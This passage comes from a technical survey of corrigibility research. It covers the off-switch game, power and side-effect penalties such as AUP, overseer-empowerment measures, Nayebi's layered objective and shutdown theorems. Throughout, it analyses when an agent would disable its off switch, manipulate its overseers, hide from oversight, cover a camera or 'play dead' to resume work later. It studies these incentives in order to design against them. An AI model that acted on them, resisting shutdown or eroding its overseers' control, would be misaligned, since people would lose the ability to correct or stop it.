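| 99% | 3.94 | 3.96 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its plan gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of a mistaken shutdown gives it a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor.

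### What the game assumes

One assumption is that the robot is uncertain about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that if designers make the robot less sure than its evidence warrants, it produces less value for the person, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Uncertainty matters most when people make mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is only boundedly rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

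The overseer's decisions must also track the plan's value well enough. A fixed error rate is a crude way to model this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people mostly err when little is at stake, while *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any pattern of beliefs and errors and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. However, in games where the robot and the person each see only part of the situation, giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to defer, because deferring itself conveys information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reports this result, which comes from Garber and colleagues.

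Finally, the robot must have no better way to get the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot can learn the plan's value for certain by running a test that reduces its payoff by c. Testing is then worth 2 − c, which is better than deferring if c is less than 3e. If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot should prefer any test that reduces its payoff by less than 0.3.

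The robot could also ask the person for advice and remain free to ignore it. If the person's advice is as accurate as their decisions about the switch, the robot should follow it when e is below 1/3 and carry out the plan regardless when e is higher. It then gets 2 − 3e or 1, whichever is larger, so it never does worse than a robot that has to accept the person's decision. The benefit of exposure in the off-switch game therefore comes from the person's information. The game has no option to ask for advice, so the robot can get that information only through exposure. Exposure would still be worthwhile if the person refused to help a robot they couldn't stop, as in Schelling's bargain.

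In the off-switch game, a robot defers because it is uncertain about what the person wants, but robots may have other reasons to defer. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the robot's learned rewards lead it to defer when the risks are high, even if it isn't uncertain about what the person wants.

### The argument that an override is always a cost

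In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that human override disadvantages an agent whatever its goal, which looks like the opposite conclusion. The paper is a preprint that he revised through 45 rounds of criticism by panels of language models, which he says is no substitute for peer review.

Clark builds on Omohundro's point that an agent serves its present goal badly if someone stops it or changes that goal. If people do so with probability v, and the average loss when they do is L, the agent's expected success falls by d = vL. For example, the robot with the forklift gets a reward of 1 for doing its job and 0 for being off, so a 30% risk of shutdown lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.7. Clark admits that the claim is almost true by definition under his stated conditions.

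Clark's argument doesn't contradict the off-switch game, because he assumes that the agent's goal is "settled", by which he means that the agent sees no corrective value in being overridden. The robot in the off-switch game does see such value, because the person stops only bad plans, and Clark accepts that his argument doesn't apply to that robot. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that is certain of its goal but expects its overseers to catch its mistakes in pursuing that goal.

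Clark also holds fixed the resources that people supply, which excludes Schelling's bargain. He compares an agent that people might override with one that has the same resources but less risk of override. For the forklift robot, he would compare 0.7 with 1. Schelling's example is instead about what the agent would have if nobody could stop it, which for this robot is job A and a reward of 0.6.

Clark does allow for lost resources when he considers whether an agent would remove the people who can override it. If it succeeded, the agent would gain d but lose S, the value of everything those people supply. The same subtraction applies to the forklift robot. It would gain 0.3 by disabling the switch, but lose 0.4 if the owner then took away the forklift. In that case, it should leave the switch alone even if disabling it took no resources and were certain to work.

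The loss from an override also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Clark's claim requires overrides to cause a loss on average, but a robot whose goal is to save electricity can gain from being shut down. Clark mentions agents designed to want shutdown as an exception. He also excludes goals that themselves require people to exist and do well, and treats them separately.

In Clark's view, such goals don't always protect an overseer's control. An agent that wants to maximise total human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it might still manipulate the few people who can override it. Clark assumes there are about 20,000 of these people in a population of 8.1 billion, or roughly 2.5 in a million. If manipulation harms only them, and the agent simply adds up everyone's welfare, the harm hardly affects the total. The calculation also assumes that the agent could gain as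 much welfare as the whole population has. The result would change if the agent expected its overseers to correct its mistakes, because it would lose those corrections by manipulating them.

The off-switch game gives less reason to accept modification than shutdown. A robot that wants to serve a particular person can learn from that person's decision to stop a plan. If someone replaces that goal, the robot will no longer use what it learns to serve that person. Clark therefore thinks that uncertainty about a goal makes agents more willing to accept shutdown than a new goal.

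### Direct scores and scores by effect

It is better to score exposure to shutdown only through its effects on what the agent can do than to add or subtract points whenever someone else can switch the agent off. Adding points would raise the robot's score even when the person who can switch it off is a thief. It would also count the forklift bargain twice, because the third job already raises the score. Subtracting points would count the risk of shutdown twice, because q already lowers the score.

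This requires a model that includes those effects. For Schelling's bargain, the jobs available to the robot must depend on whether it has a switch. The informational benefit is harder to include, and POWER misses it because it in effect assumes that the robot knows its goal. If an analyst treats the plan's two possible values as two possible goals, the robot carries out the plan in one case and switches itself off in the other. It averages 2 with or without the overseer.

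Inclusion can count the benefit if the plan's quality is a hidden fact about the world. Suppose the plan is equally likely to turn out well or badly. Without the option to defer, the robot can carry out the plan, do nothing, or randomise between the two. Deferring to a person who never errs gives it an even chance of a good result or nothing, which no mixture of its other options can match, so adding the option to defer gives the robot more power. But if the overseer also takes away its ability to act at once, the robot loses the lottery between good and bad results and gains the one between a good result and nothing, and inclusion can't rank the two positions.

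Someone designing an agent, as opposed to measuring its power, can have good reasons to reward exposure to shutdown directly. Nayebi's proposed objective gives the agent a point for waiting for human approval and takes one away for acting at once or switching itself off. A separate term penalises changes to the chance that the off switch will work. These terms outweigh the agent's task, so it defers even to an overseer who often makes mistakes. Nayebi also proves that an agent can accept correction without benefiting anyone. In the off-switch example, deferring to a person who is wrong 80% of the time has an expected value of −0.4, which is worse than doing nothing.

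Scoring exposure by its effects also doesn't show why an overseer leaves the switch alone. Clark distinguishes trust, where the overseer has an accurate view of the agent and chooses not to intervene, from capture, where the agent has damaged the overseer's information or ability to respond. Suppose the overseer of the forklift robot stops using the switch after watching it drive safely for a year. The robot's POWER rises from 0.675 to 0.75. It would rise by the same amount if the robot had covered the camera and the overseer no longer saw any reason to intervene. An analyst should therefore report, alongside the score, who can switch the robot off and what they can see of its behaviour.

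## Putting a power measure into an agent's objective

Designers can also change how an agent behaves by including a power measure in its objective. Simply penalising power would be a mistake, because no state gives the agent less power than being off, so it could gain by switching itself off. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) set the more careful goal of giving the agent a reason to accept shutdown but no reason to cause it.

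### Penalising changes in the agent's own power

This target comes from research on side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that must cross a room quickly, with a vase standing in the shortest path. If its reward depends only on speed, it will break the vase. A ban on irreversible changes would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward r:

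r − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the difference between them, and β is the weight of the penalty. One simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, but then breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states x:

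d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In the simplest version, R(s; x) is the probability that an agent starting from s reaches x if it tries, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose the robot leaves the hub for job A, and the baseline is the hub without a switch. The robot can no longer reach the hub or job B, which are two of the example's four states, so the penalty is 1/2. The weight β must be small enough that the job's reward still outweighs the weighted penalty.

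Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the design in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals in place of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the optimal value for auxiliary goal i after the agent takes action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises an adjusted reward:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

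adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty is a share of what the agent could attain after doing nothing. Turner and colleagues expect that an agent able to pursue many other goals will usually be able to pursue the correct one too, even if the auxiliary set doesn't include it, because goals tend to require the same things. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. In their experiments, five random goals were enough to prevent a side effect.

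The weight λ is harder to choose. If finishing the task ends the episode, the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal, so a task worth 1 earns only 1 − λ. An agent with λ above 1 therefore never finishes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the agent runs, using a statistical method that limits how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

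### What to compare the agent with

Using the starting state as the baseline, which seems natural, makes the agent resist changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner. Nobody can restore the dish once the diner has eaten it, so the agent takes it off the belt.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This causes a problem when the agent's task is to save a vase from falling off the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. To end the penalty, the agent collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt. Both papers recommend a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. With this baseline, the agent is penalized for the rescue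 only once, when it earns the reward.

The designer must also decide whether to penalise gains as well as losses. Relative reachability penalises only losses, while AUP penalises changes in either direction. Turner and colleagues justify penalising gains with the case of shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from its overseer can pursue more goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

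Suppose the overseer will switch the robot off at the hub in two steps unless the robot first disables the switch. A robot that disables it can do either job but can no longer reach the off state. The table shows the size of the effect as the average penalty per auxiliary goal, before scaling, with independent uniform rewards. The penalties don't account for the time it takes to disable the switch.

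| Baseline | Changes counted | Penalty for disabling the switch | Penalty for accepting shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | All | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Never having acted | All | 1/3 at every step | 0 |
| Doing nothing from now on | All | 1/3 | 0 |
| Doing nothing from now on | Losses only | 1/12 | 0 |
| Doing nothing for one step | All | 1/12 | 0 |

On average, the best of the three options (the two jobs and off) is worth 3/4, the better job is worth 2/3, and off is worth 1/2. When the switch is disabled, goals that favour a job contribute an average gain of 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, and goals that favour off contribute an average loss of 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12. AUP adds the gain and the loss to get 1/3. The change in POWER is the gain minus the loss, or 1/6, so AUP penalises disabling the switch more than a penalty on the change in POWER would.

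When the baseline is the starting state, the robot receives a larger penalty for accepting shutdown than for preventing it. Shutdown, like the diner eating the sushi, is a change the agent didn't cause.

### A gridworld with an off switch

Turner and colleagues tested the design in gridworlds, small environments made of cells. In one called Correction, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, but the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the off switch by touching it. The agent can't reach the goal in two steps, so the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and fail at its task.

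The reward formulas imply different behaviour for different designs. With λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the incentives are roughly as follows:

- An ordinary learner with no penalty earns 1 by disabling the switch, so it does.
- Relative reachability gives no protection either. Nothing is reachable after shutdown, so disabling the switch can't make any state less reachable than in the baseline.
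- AUP that counts only losses also lets the agent disable the switch for free. The agent then earns 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 at the goal.
- AUP with a starting-state baseline gives the agent a second reason to disable the switch, because it penalises being shut down.
- AUP that compares the agent with never having acted charges it about 0.67 for every step it stays on, which soon costs more than the goal is worth.
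- AUP with the stepwise baseline and a long enough look-ahead charges about 0.67 for disabling the switch. The goal then adds 0.33, so the whole plan is worth about −0.34, and doing nothing is better.

The simplest form of AUP, which learns by trial and error and looks only one step ahead, failed the test. Turner and colleagues explain that the agent can disable the switch one step before it has to. If it did nothing at that step, it could still disable the switch at the next one, so there is little difference between acting and doing nothing. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, they put the penalty at 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount rate of 0.996.

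They address this by simulating what would happen if the agent kept doing nothing until the ninth step. A shutdown due after that step would cause the same problem. Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by comparing the two simulated futures at every later step and giving distant steps less weight.

Even with perfect foresight, AUP protects the switch only to the extent that the overseer is likely to use it. If the switch at the hub fires with probability q, disabling it changes what the agent can attain by an average of q/3. The penalty is 0.1 at q = 0.3 and 0 at q = 0. A robot that expects its overseer never to press the switch could therefore disable it without penalty, although the overseer could then no longer change their mind.

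### Measuring the overseer's power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) trace this kind of problem to the choice of whose options to measure. AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent's actions rule out for the agent, not what people can still do. If the overseer's options are measured instead, a working off switch raises the score because it is one of the overseer's abilities.

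In a 2021 forum post, Turner proposed a measure of this kind, called policy-modification corrigibility. (Corrigibility is an agent's openness to correction.) It is the largest possible mutual information between the human's policy now and the AI's policy at some later time n, given the current state and the AI's current policy:

max I(human's policy; AI's policy at time n)

The maximum is over probability distributions on the human's policies. Like empowerment, this measure is a channel capacity, but the channel runs from the overseer to the rule the agent follows. It therefore counts an engineer's direct changes to the agent's weights, which plasticity does not count.

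Suppose the robot will do job A unless the overseer retrains it to do job B or switches it off. If the model treats being off as a policy of doing nothing, the robot could end up with any of three policies, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. A robot scores 1 bit if it would disable the switch but accept retraining, and 0 if it would resist both. The drawback is that the measure counts all differences between policies equally. If the overseer could only choose which of eight colours the robot's lamp shows while it works, the score would be 3 bits.

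Another forum post, *Corrigibility, Much more detail than anyone wants to Read*, uses a simpler measure, the number of futures the agent leaves open to a person. The agent's objective combines this number with its own goal, using a weight to set the trade-off. Disabling the off switch closes every future in which the person shuts the agent down, so it lowers the score. But if 99 of the person's 100 futures don't involve the switch, the loss is only 1%, which a valuable task could outweigh. The post's author suspects that in some toy models the agent would ignore its shutdown button whatever the weight. A commenter adds that people sometimes want fewer futures, such as when they glue a vase to a shelf so it can't fall. An agent that cared only about keeping their futures open might stop them.

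### The ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham measure how well people can attain goals they might have. A goal is a set of states in which the person would be satisfied. For each possible goal g, the measure takes C(g), the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. This depends on the robot's policy and on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. The person's power in bits is then

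I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from several axioms. Under one, adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. Another ranks reliable control over a few goals above unreliable control over many, which requires ζ to be above 1. They suggest ζ = 2.

Suppose the overseer might want the robot at job A, at job B or off. With ζ = 2 and no delay, the overseer's power depends on the robot's behaviour as follows:

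| The robot … | Chance of attaining each goal (job A, job B, off) | Overseer's power |
|---|---|---|
| obeys every command | 1, 1, 1 | 1.58 bits |
| obeys every command seven times in ten, and otherwise jams | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.56 bits |
| disables its switch but accepts either job | 1, 1, 0 | 1 bit |
| always does job A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| picks one of the three at random | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.58 bits |

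Disabling the switch now lowers the score by 0.58 bits, however unlikely the overseer is to want the robot off. The score in the last row is deliberately negative, as Heitzig and Potham chose ζ = 2 partly because it scores complete control by chance as far below zero as complete control by the person is above it.

A robot usually affects more than one person, so they combine the scores of everyone involved:

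P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

A larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any increase for one other person who also has 1 bit. With ξ = 2, it outweighs any increases for three such people. The long-term score then combines P over all future steps u:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

The parameter η makes the robot avoid periods when people have little power, and ρ makes it avoid uncertainty. The robot usually chooses actions that lead to a high L, but not always the one that leads to the highest, because the measure may leave out something important about power.

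Some of the behaviour this produces resembles obedience. If a person makes mistakes in 10% of their orders and their discount factor γ is 0.99, the robot does best to ask for confirmation once before it acts. This raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly, because a correct order would take longer to carry out and the person might fail to confirm it.

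### Pausing and destroying the robot

Heitzig and Potham also examine a robot with two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The robot decides which buttons work. A person has y bits of power with the robot's help and only x without it. Each working button adds one bit, because the person may want the robot paused or destroyed. At each step, the robot expects the person to pause it with probability p and to destroy it with probability q.

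The pause button adds one bit but reduces the robot's help by about p(y − x) bits on average, so the robot leaves it working if p(y − x) is below about 1. The destroy button also adds one bit, but a person who presses it loses the robot's help forever. In a simulation with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, the robot keeps the pause button if p is below about 1/11, and disables the destroy button unless q is negligible. At p = 5%, the limit for q is about one in a thousand, according to the paper's approximate formula.

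These thresholds are probably too generous. In the definition of L, the number of bits is an exponent of 2, but in the proof about the buttons it is the base, raised to a negative power. The proof's version makes large losses of power count for much less than they should. Under the definition, with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, the simulation's other figures give a limit for p of about 1/1000 instead of 1/11. The robot would then disable its pause button for nearly any overseer who used it.

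Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot would sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They are unsure whether this is a fault, because it happens only when refusing increases human power according to the measure. But people most need a destroy button when the robot's measure, or its model of the world, is wrong. Heitzig and Potham leave this out of their analysis by assuming that people press the buttons at fixed rates, regardless of what the robot is doing. As in the off-switch game, an agent has no reason to value a shutdown that is unrelated to its mistakes. In an appendix, they suggest that the robot should allow for a small chance of becoming corrupted and working against people. That might give it a reason to keep the destroy button, but they don't analyse the buttons under this assumption.

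### How attaining goals relates to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this measure with empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events, so it measures how much an observer could learn about what the person wanted by watching what happened. They prove that

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from the person's actions to events ≤ empowerment

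Here B is a minimum calculated from the person's power I. For N equally likely goals, no two of which can be satisfied by the same course of events, let e = 1 − 2ᴵ/N. If e is at most (N − 1)/N, then

B = log₂ N − H(e) − e · log₂(N − 1)

where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. Otherwise B is 0. The reasoning is that an observer can guess the person's goal by looking at which goal came true. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, so events must carry information about the goal. The information can reach events only through the person's actions, which explains the upper limits.

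The inequalities don't work in reverse. Suppose an overseer wants the robot either running or off and has a button for each. Each button works 90% of the time and otherwise jams the robot in the same way. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits, and with ζ = 1 the minimum B is 0.53. If someone crosses the wires, so that "run" switches the robot off and "off" keeps it running, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the wiring can tell what the overseer wanted as well as before. But the overseer never gets that outcome, so B falls to 0.

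Empowerment can also be high when the person can attain nothing, as in the example of the board of lights. A robot that maximised its overseer's empowerment would likewise replace the overseer's working off switch (1 bit) with control of the lamp's eight colours (3 bits). A robot that maximised Heitzig and Potham's measure would refuse this exchange if no goal on the list concerned the colour.

This protection depends on which goals are on the list. If the only goals are having the robot at job A and at job B, the overseer has 1 bit of power whether or not the switch works, so the robot loses nothing by disabling it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximises this measure can exploit how the list of goals is chosen. They do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself.

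Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using one of their results to monitor systems instead. The result gives a minimum for goal revelation based on two figures that an analyst can estimate from records: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many goals an average course of events satisfies. For example, if there are three possible goals, people attain theirs 90% of the time, and every course of events satisfies exactly one, goal revelation is at least 1.02 bits. A fall in this minimum could mean that people are losing control. The researchers advise against training a system to raise it, because that would corrupt the measurement.

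### Giving the switch priority over the task

In all these designs, a valuable enough task or enough help to people can outweigh the loss of a switch. Nayebi tries to rule this out. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with the largest weight first:

| Term | Score in each round |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
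| U₂, switch access | Minus the size of any change in the probability that the off switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, caution | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary scores |
| U₅, task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B |

The caution term is a version of AUP for an agent that is unsure which state it is in. The switch term has the same form, and its only auxiliary score is whether the overseer's switch works, so it applies AUP's method to the overseer's power instead of the agent's.

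The weights must be far enough apart that lower terms can't add up to outweigh a higher one. Suppose B is 4, as in the earlier example of a plan worth +4 or −2, and an irreversible step always lowers the caution term by at least 0.5. The weights 31, 19, 18, 17 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting is worth 62 more than acting at once on the highest-weighted term. By acting at once, the agent could gain at most 36 from truthfulness, 17 from caution and 8 from the task, or 61 in total. It can't gain anything on switch access, because an agent that waits leaves the switch as it was and already has the best possible score on that term.

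Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible steps, and only then to be as useful as possible. This holds however information is divided between the agent and the human. Proving that the policy also benefits people requires two further assumptions. First, the human must switch the agent off whenever, as far as they can tell, stopping is better than going on. An overseer who is wrong 80% of the time violates this assumption. Second, shutting down at the start must not be harmful on average.

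A real agent would have to learn the five terms from data, and would do so imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi shows that the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 3.1, so a total error of 0.01 allows violations in up to about 3.1% of rounds. Widening the gaps between the weights lowers the constant, but a mistake in a heavily weighted term then adds more to the total error.

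### Where the guarantee stops

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but under a condition that limits it severely. Each of three safety margins must be larger than

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ)

One of these margins is always smaller than α₄. The sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which puts γ below 1/9. Such an agent discounts a reward two steps ahead to less than an eightieth of its value. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead, which have the most to gain by interfering with a switch early.

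The guarantee also lasts only as long as the agent keeps its objective. Nayebi requires any agent it creates to inherit the same five terms, but an attacker might overwrite them. He proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Such a program could also determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, which is known to be impossible. Nayebi recommends checking agents over a fixed number of steps, which is feasible. He also notes that the available methods for scoring truthfulness and caution work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and that agents working for hours will need better ones.

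The switch term penalises changes in either direction, as AUP does, so it discourages the agent from repairing a faulty switch. Suppose a loose wire makes the switch work only half the time. A robot that fixed the wire would raise the probability that the switch works from 0.5 to 1 and lose 0.5 on the second most important term, while a robot that left the fault alone would lose nothing. With the weights above, the loss is 9.5, more than any improvement in the task could offset. Yet *Corrigibility, Much more detail than anyone wants to Read* quotes a definition under which a corrigible agent should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell its programmers about them. The problem would disappear if the term penalised only decreases in the probability that the switch works. The same change wouldn't be safe for AUP, because an increase in the agent's own power may come from escaping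 shutdown, whereas a more reliable switch gives the overseer more control.

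## Whether a power score predicts how an agent treats shutdown

A power score describes an agent's options, and agents with the same options can treat an off switch in opposite ways. A robot at the hub with its own switch has a POWER of 3/4 whether it wants to move boxes or save electricity, but it will use the switch only if it wants to save electricity.

Trained agents differ in the same way. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a small gridworld where an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays its shutdown. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces agents that press the button, because a longer run yields more coins. Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents along the lines of Thornley's POST proposal to choose a run length at random and then collect as many coins as they can. Any measure that leaves out the agent's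 own goal gives both kinds of agent the same score.

### What has to be added

To predict how an agent treats shutdown, the most important thing to know besides its power score is whether it prefers running or being off. Thorstad describes a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can raise or lower the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose the agent's preferences meet some standard consistency conditions, it plans ahead, and it doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. Then it will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to get while running, and reliably cause the press if it prefers what follows shutdown. POWER averages over many goals, so it can't show which of the two a particular agent prefers.

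An agent with several goals must also weigh them against each other. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, a robot might benefit from disabling its off switch and still leave it alone.

Finally, an agent's choice can depend on whether anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad compares the agent in Thornley's theorem to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting he has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's choice because the agent cares about complying, or because the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. Suppose a robot values job A at 1 and being off at 0. After a shutdown request, it believes there is a 5% chance that carrying on will cause an accident worth −30.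 The expected value of carrying on is then 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55, so it would rather be off. If the request was a false alarm, the robot's actual options and its POWER haven't changed.

This answer assumes that the agent understands the request and cares about what it implies. Thorstad accepts that someone could deny this, but says they would need a separate argument, since Thornley's theorem doesn't show that the assumption is false.

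### Agents that fall short of optimal

The theorems about POWER concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left it to future work to extend them to the policies that real systems learn. Turner and Tadepalli begin to do this with a property they call retargetability.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" treats a decision procedure as taking a setting, such as a reward function, and producing a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement of the settings turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. Suppose n rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same new setting. Each setting that favours the first set then has n settings of its own that favour the second. In every orbit (all the settings that rearrangement can produce from a given one), settings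 that favour the second set therefore outnumber those that favour the first by at least n to 1.

At the hub with the agent's own switch, off's reward can be swapped with job A's or job B's, so at least twice as many reward assignments lead the robot to a job as lead it to off. The robot doesn't have to be optimal for this to hold. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes, and for a learner that tries the options at random and then sticks with whichever seems best. A robot that picks one of the three states at random also meets the 2-to-1 ratio, since it ends up at a job two times in three whatever the rewards are.

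A procedure that makes the same choice under every setting is not retargetable. For example, a robot might always switch itself off on command, whatever its task. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a robot to resist shutdown. Designers can therefore try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by making an agent's response to shutdown independent of its task.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate their results with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. An algorithm that stays in the first room because keys are worth more than swords will leave to fetch a sword if someone swaps the two values. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better learning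 algorithms to be more retargetable. In 2022 they thought training agents was not yet dangerous, because the agents couldn't learn the complex behaviour needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

The game also shows that the prediction depends on what the rewards are attached to. The player has five possible first moves. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If each move has its own reward, most rearrangements of the rewards favour one of the other four moves. If the rewards are attached to what the player eventually reaches, most rearrangements favour climbing down. An analyst who counts moves will therefore make the opposite prediction from one who counts outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

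### Goals that training leaves open

Designers don't choose rewards at random, and training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that remain. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so its behaviour fitted the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level equally well. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

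Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that:

- the agent has learned a goal, which is equally likely to be any member of the training-compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative;
- the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training;
- the agent gives enough weight to later rewards.

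Training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent has never visited, so a goal consistent with training stays consistent when these rewards are rearranged. If shutdown is optimal under one such goal, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown suboptimal. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour either shutdown or avoiding it favour avoiding it. A robot that arrives in an unfamiliar warehouse with nine permanent jobs and an off state would therefore avoid shutdown under at least nine tenths of these goals.

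Unlike the measures described so far, the proof counts the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas POWER lets an agent that is off collect its reward forever. For a robot that can choose between two jobs and shutting off, with independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, off is best with probability 1/3 if its reward continues but only 1/300 if it arrives once. Counting the reward once suits an agent that cares only about what happens while it is running, but it would be wrong for a robot that wants the warehouse to use less electricity after it has stopped.

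Thorstad disputes the assumption that all the remaining goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will walk away from an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before and even though they could steal it, kill it or frighten children with it. Modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as whether something is theft, and apply them to new cases, so a system that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

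This is a strong objection to the figure of n/(n + 1). Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the assumption of equal chances among the simplifications they would like future work to relax. But learning general features doesn't guarantee learning the right ones. The CoinRun agent generalised from its training, but it learned to go to the end of the level instead of to the coin. How an agent treats shutdown in a new situation therefore depends on what it learned about shutdown in familiar ones. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, though he rightly notes that the theorem isn't evidence of this.

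### When acceptance of shutdown survives a change

An engineer who has seen an agent accept shutdown still needs to know whether it will do so after deployment. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies this question for small changes in the agent's setting. It represents shutdown as a set of "safe" states that the agent can't leave.

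Their first result covers agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. If every policy within ε of the optimal value reaches a safe state in N steps or fewer on average, then in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of optimal will do so in N + 1 steps or fewer. Two settings are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other where the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. The result also requires that no other state closely resembles a safe one.

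Gunter and colleagues show why this last condition is needed with the example of a robot that "plays dead". Suppose every action that used to turn the robot off now puts it in a standby state, where at each step it can try to wake up, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The two settings are almost identical by their measure of distance, but a near-optimal robot with something to gain from waking will never reach a safe state. It will appear to be off for about 1,000 steps and then resume work. An engineer who relies on the theorem must therefore check that the new setting contains no such state.

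The other result doesn't require the agent to be optimal, or even to have a reward function. It covers fixed policies that respond smoothly to their inputs, including language models. Each state contains the model's internal representation of a text, and each action is a token that the model produces. If the inputs and the environment change slightly, the probability that the model eventually reaches a safe state can fall only at a limited rate. For a single safe state, the fall per unit of change is less than

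(1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

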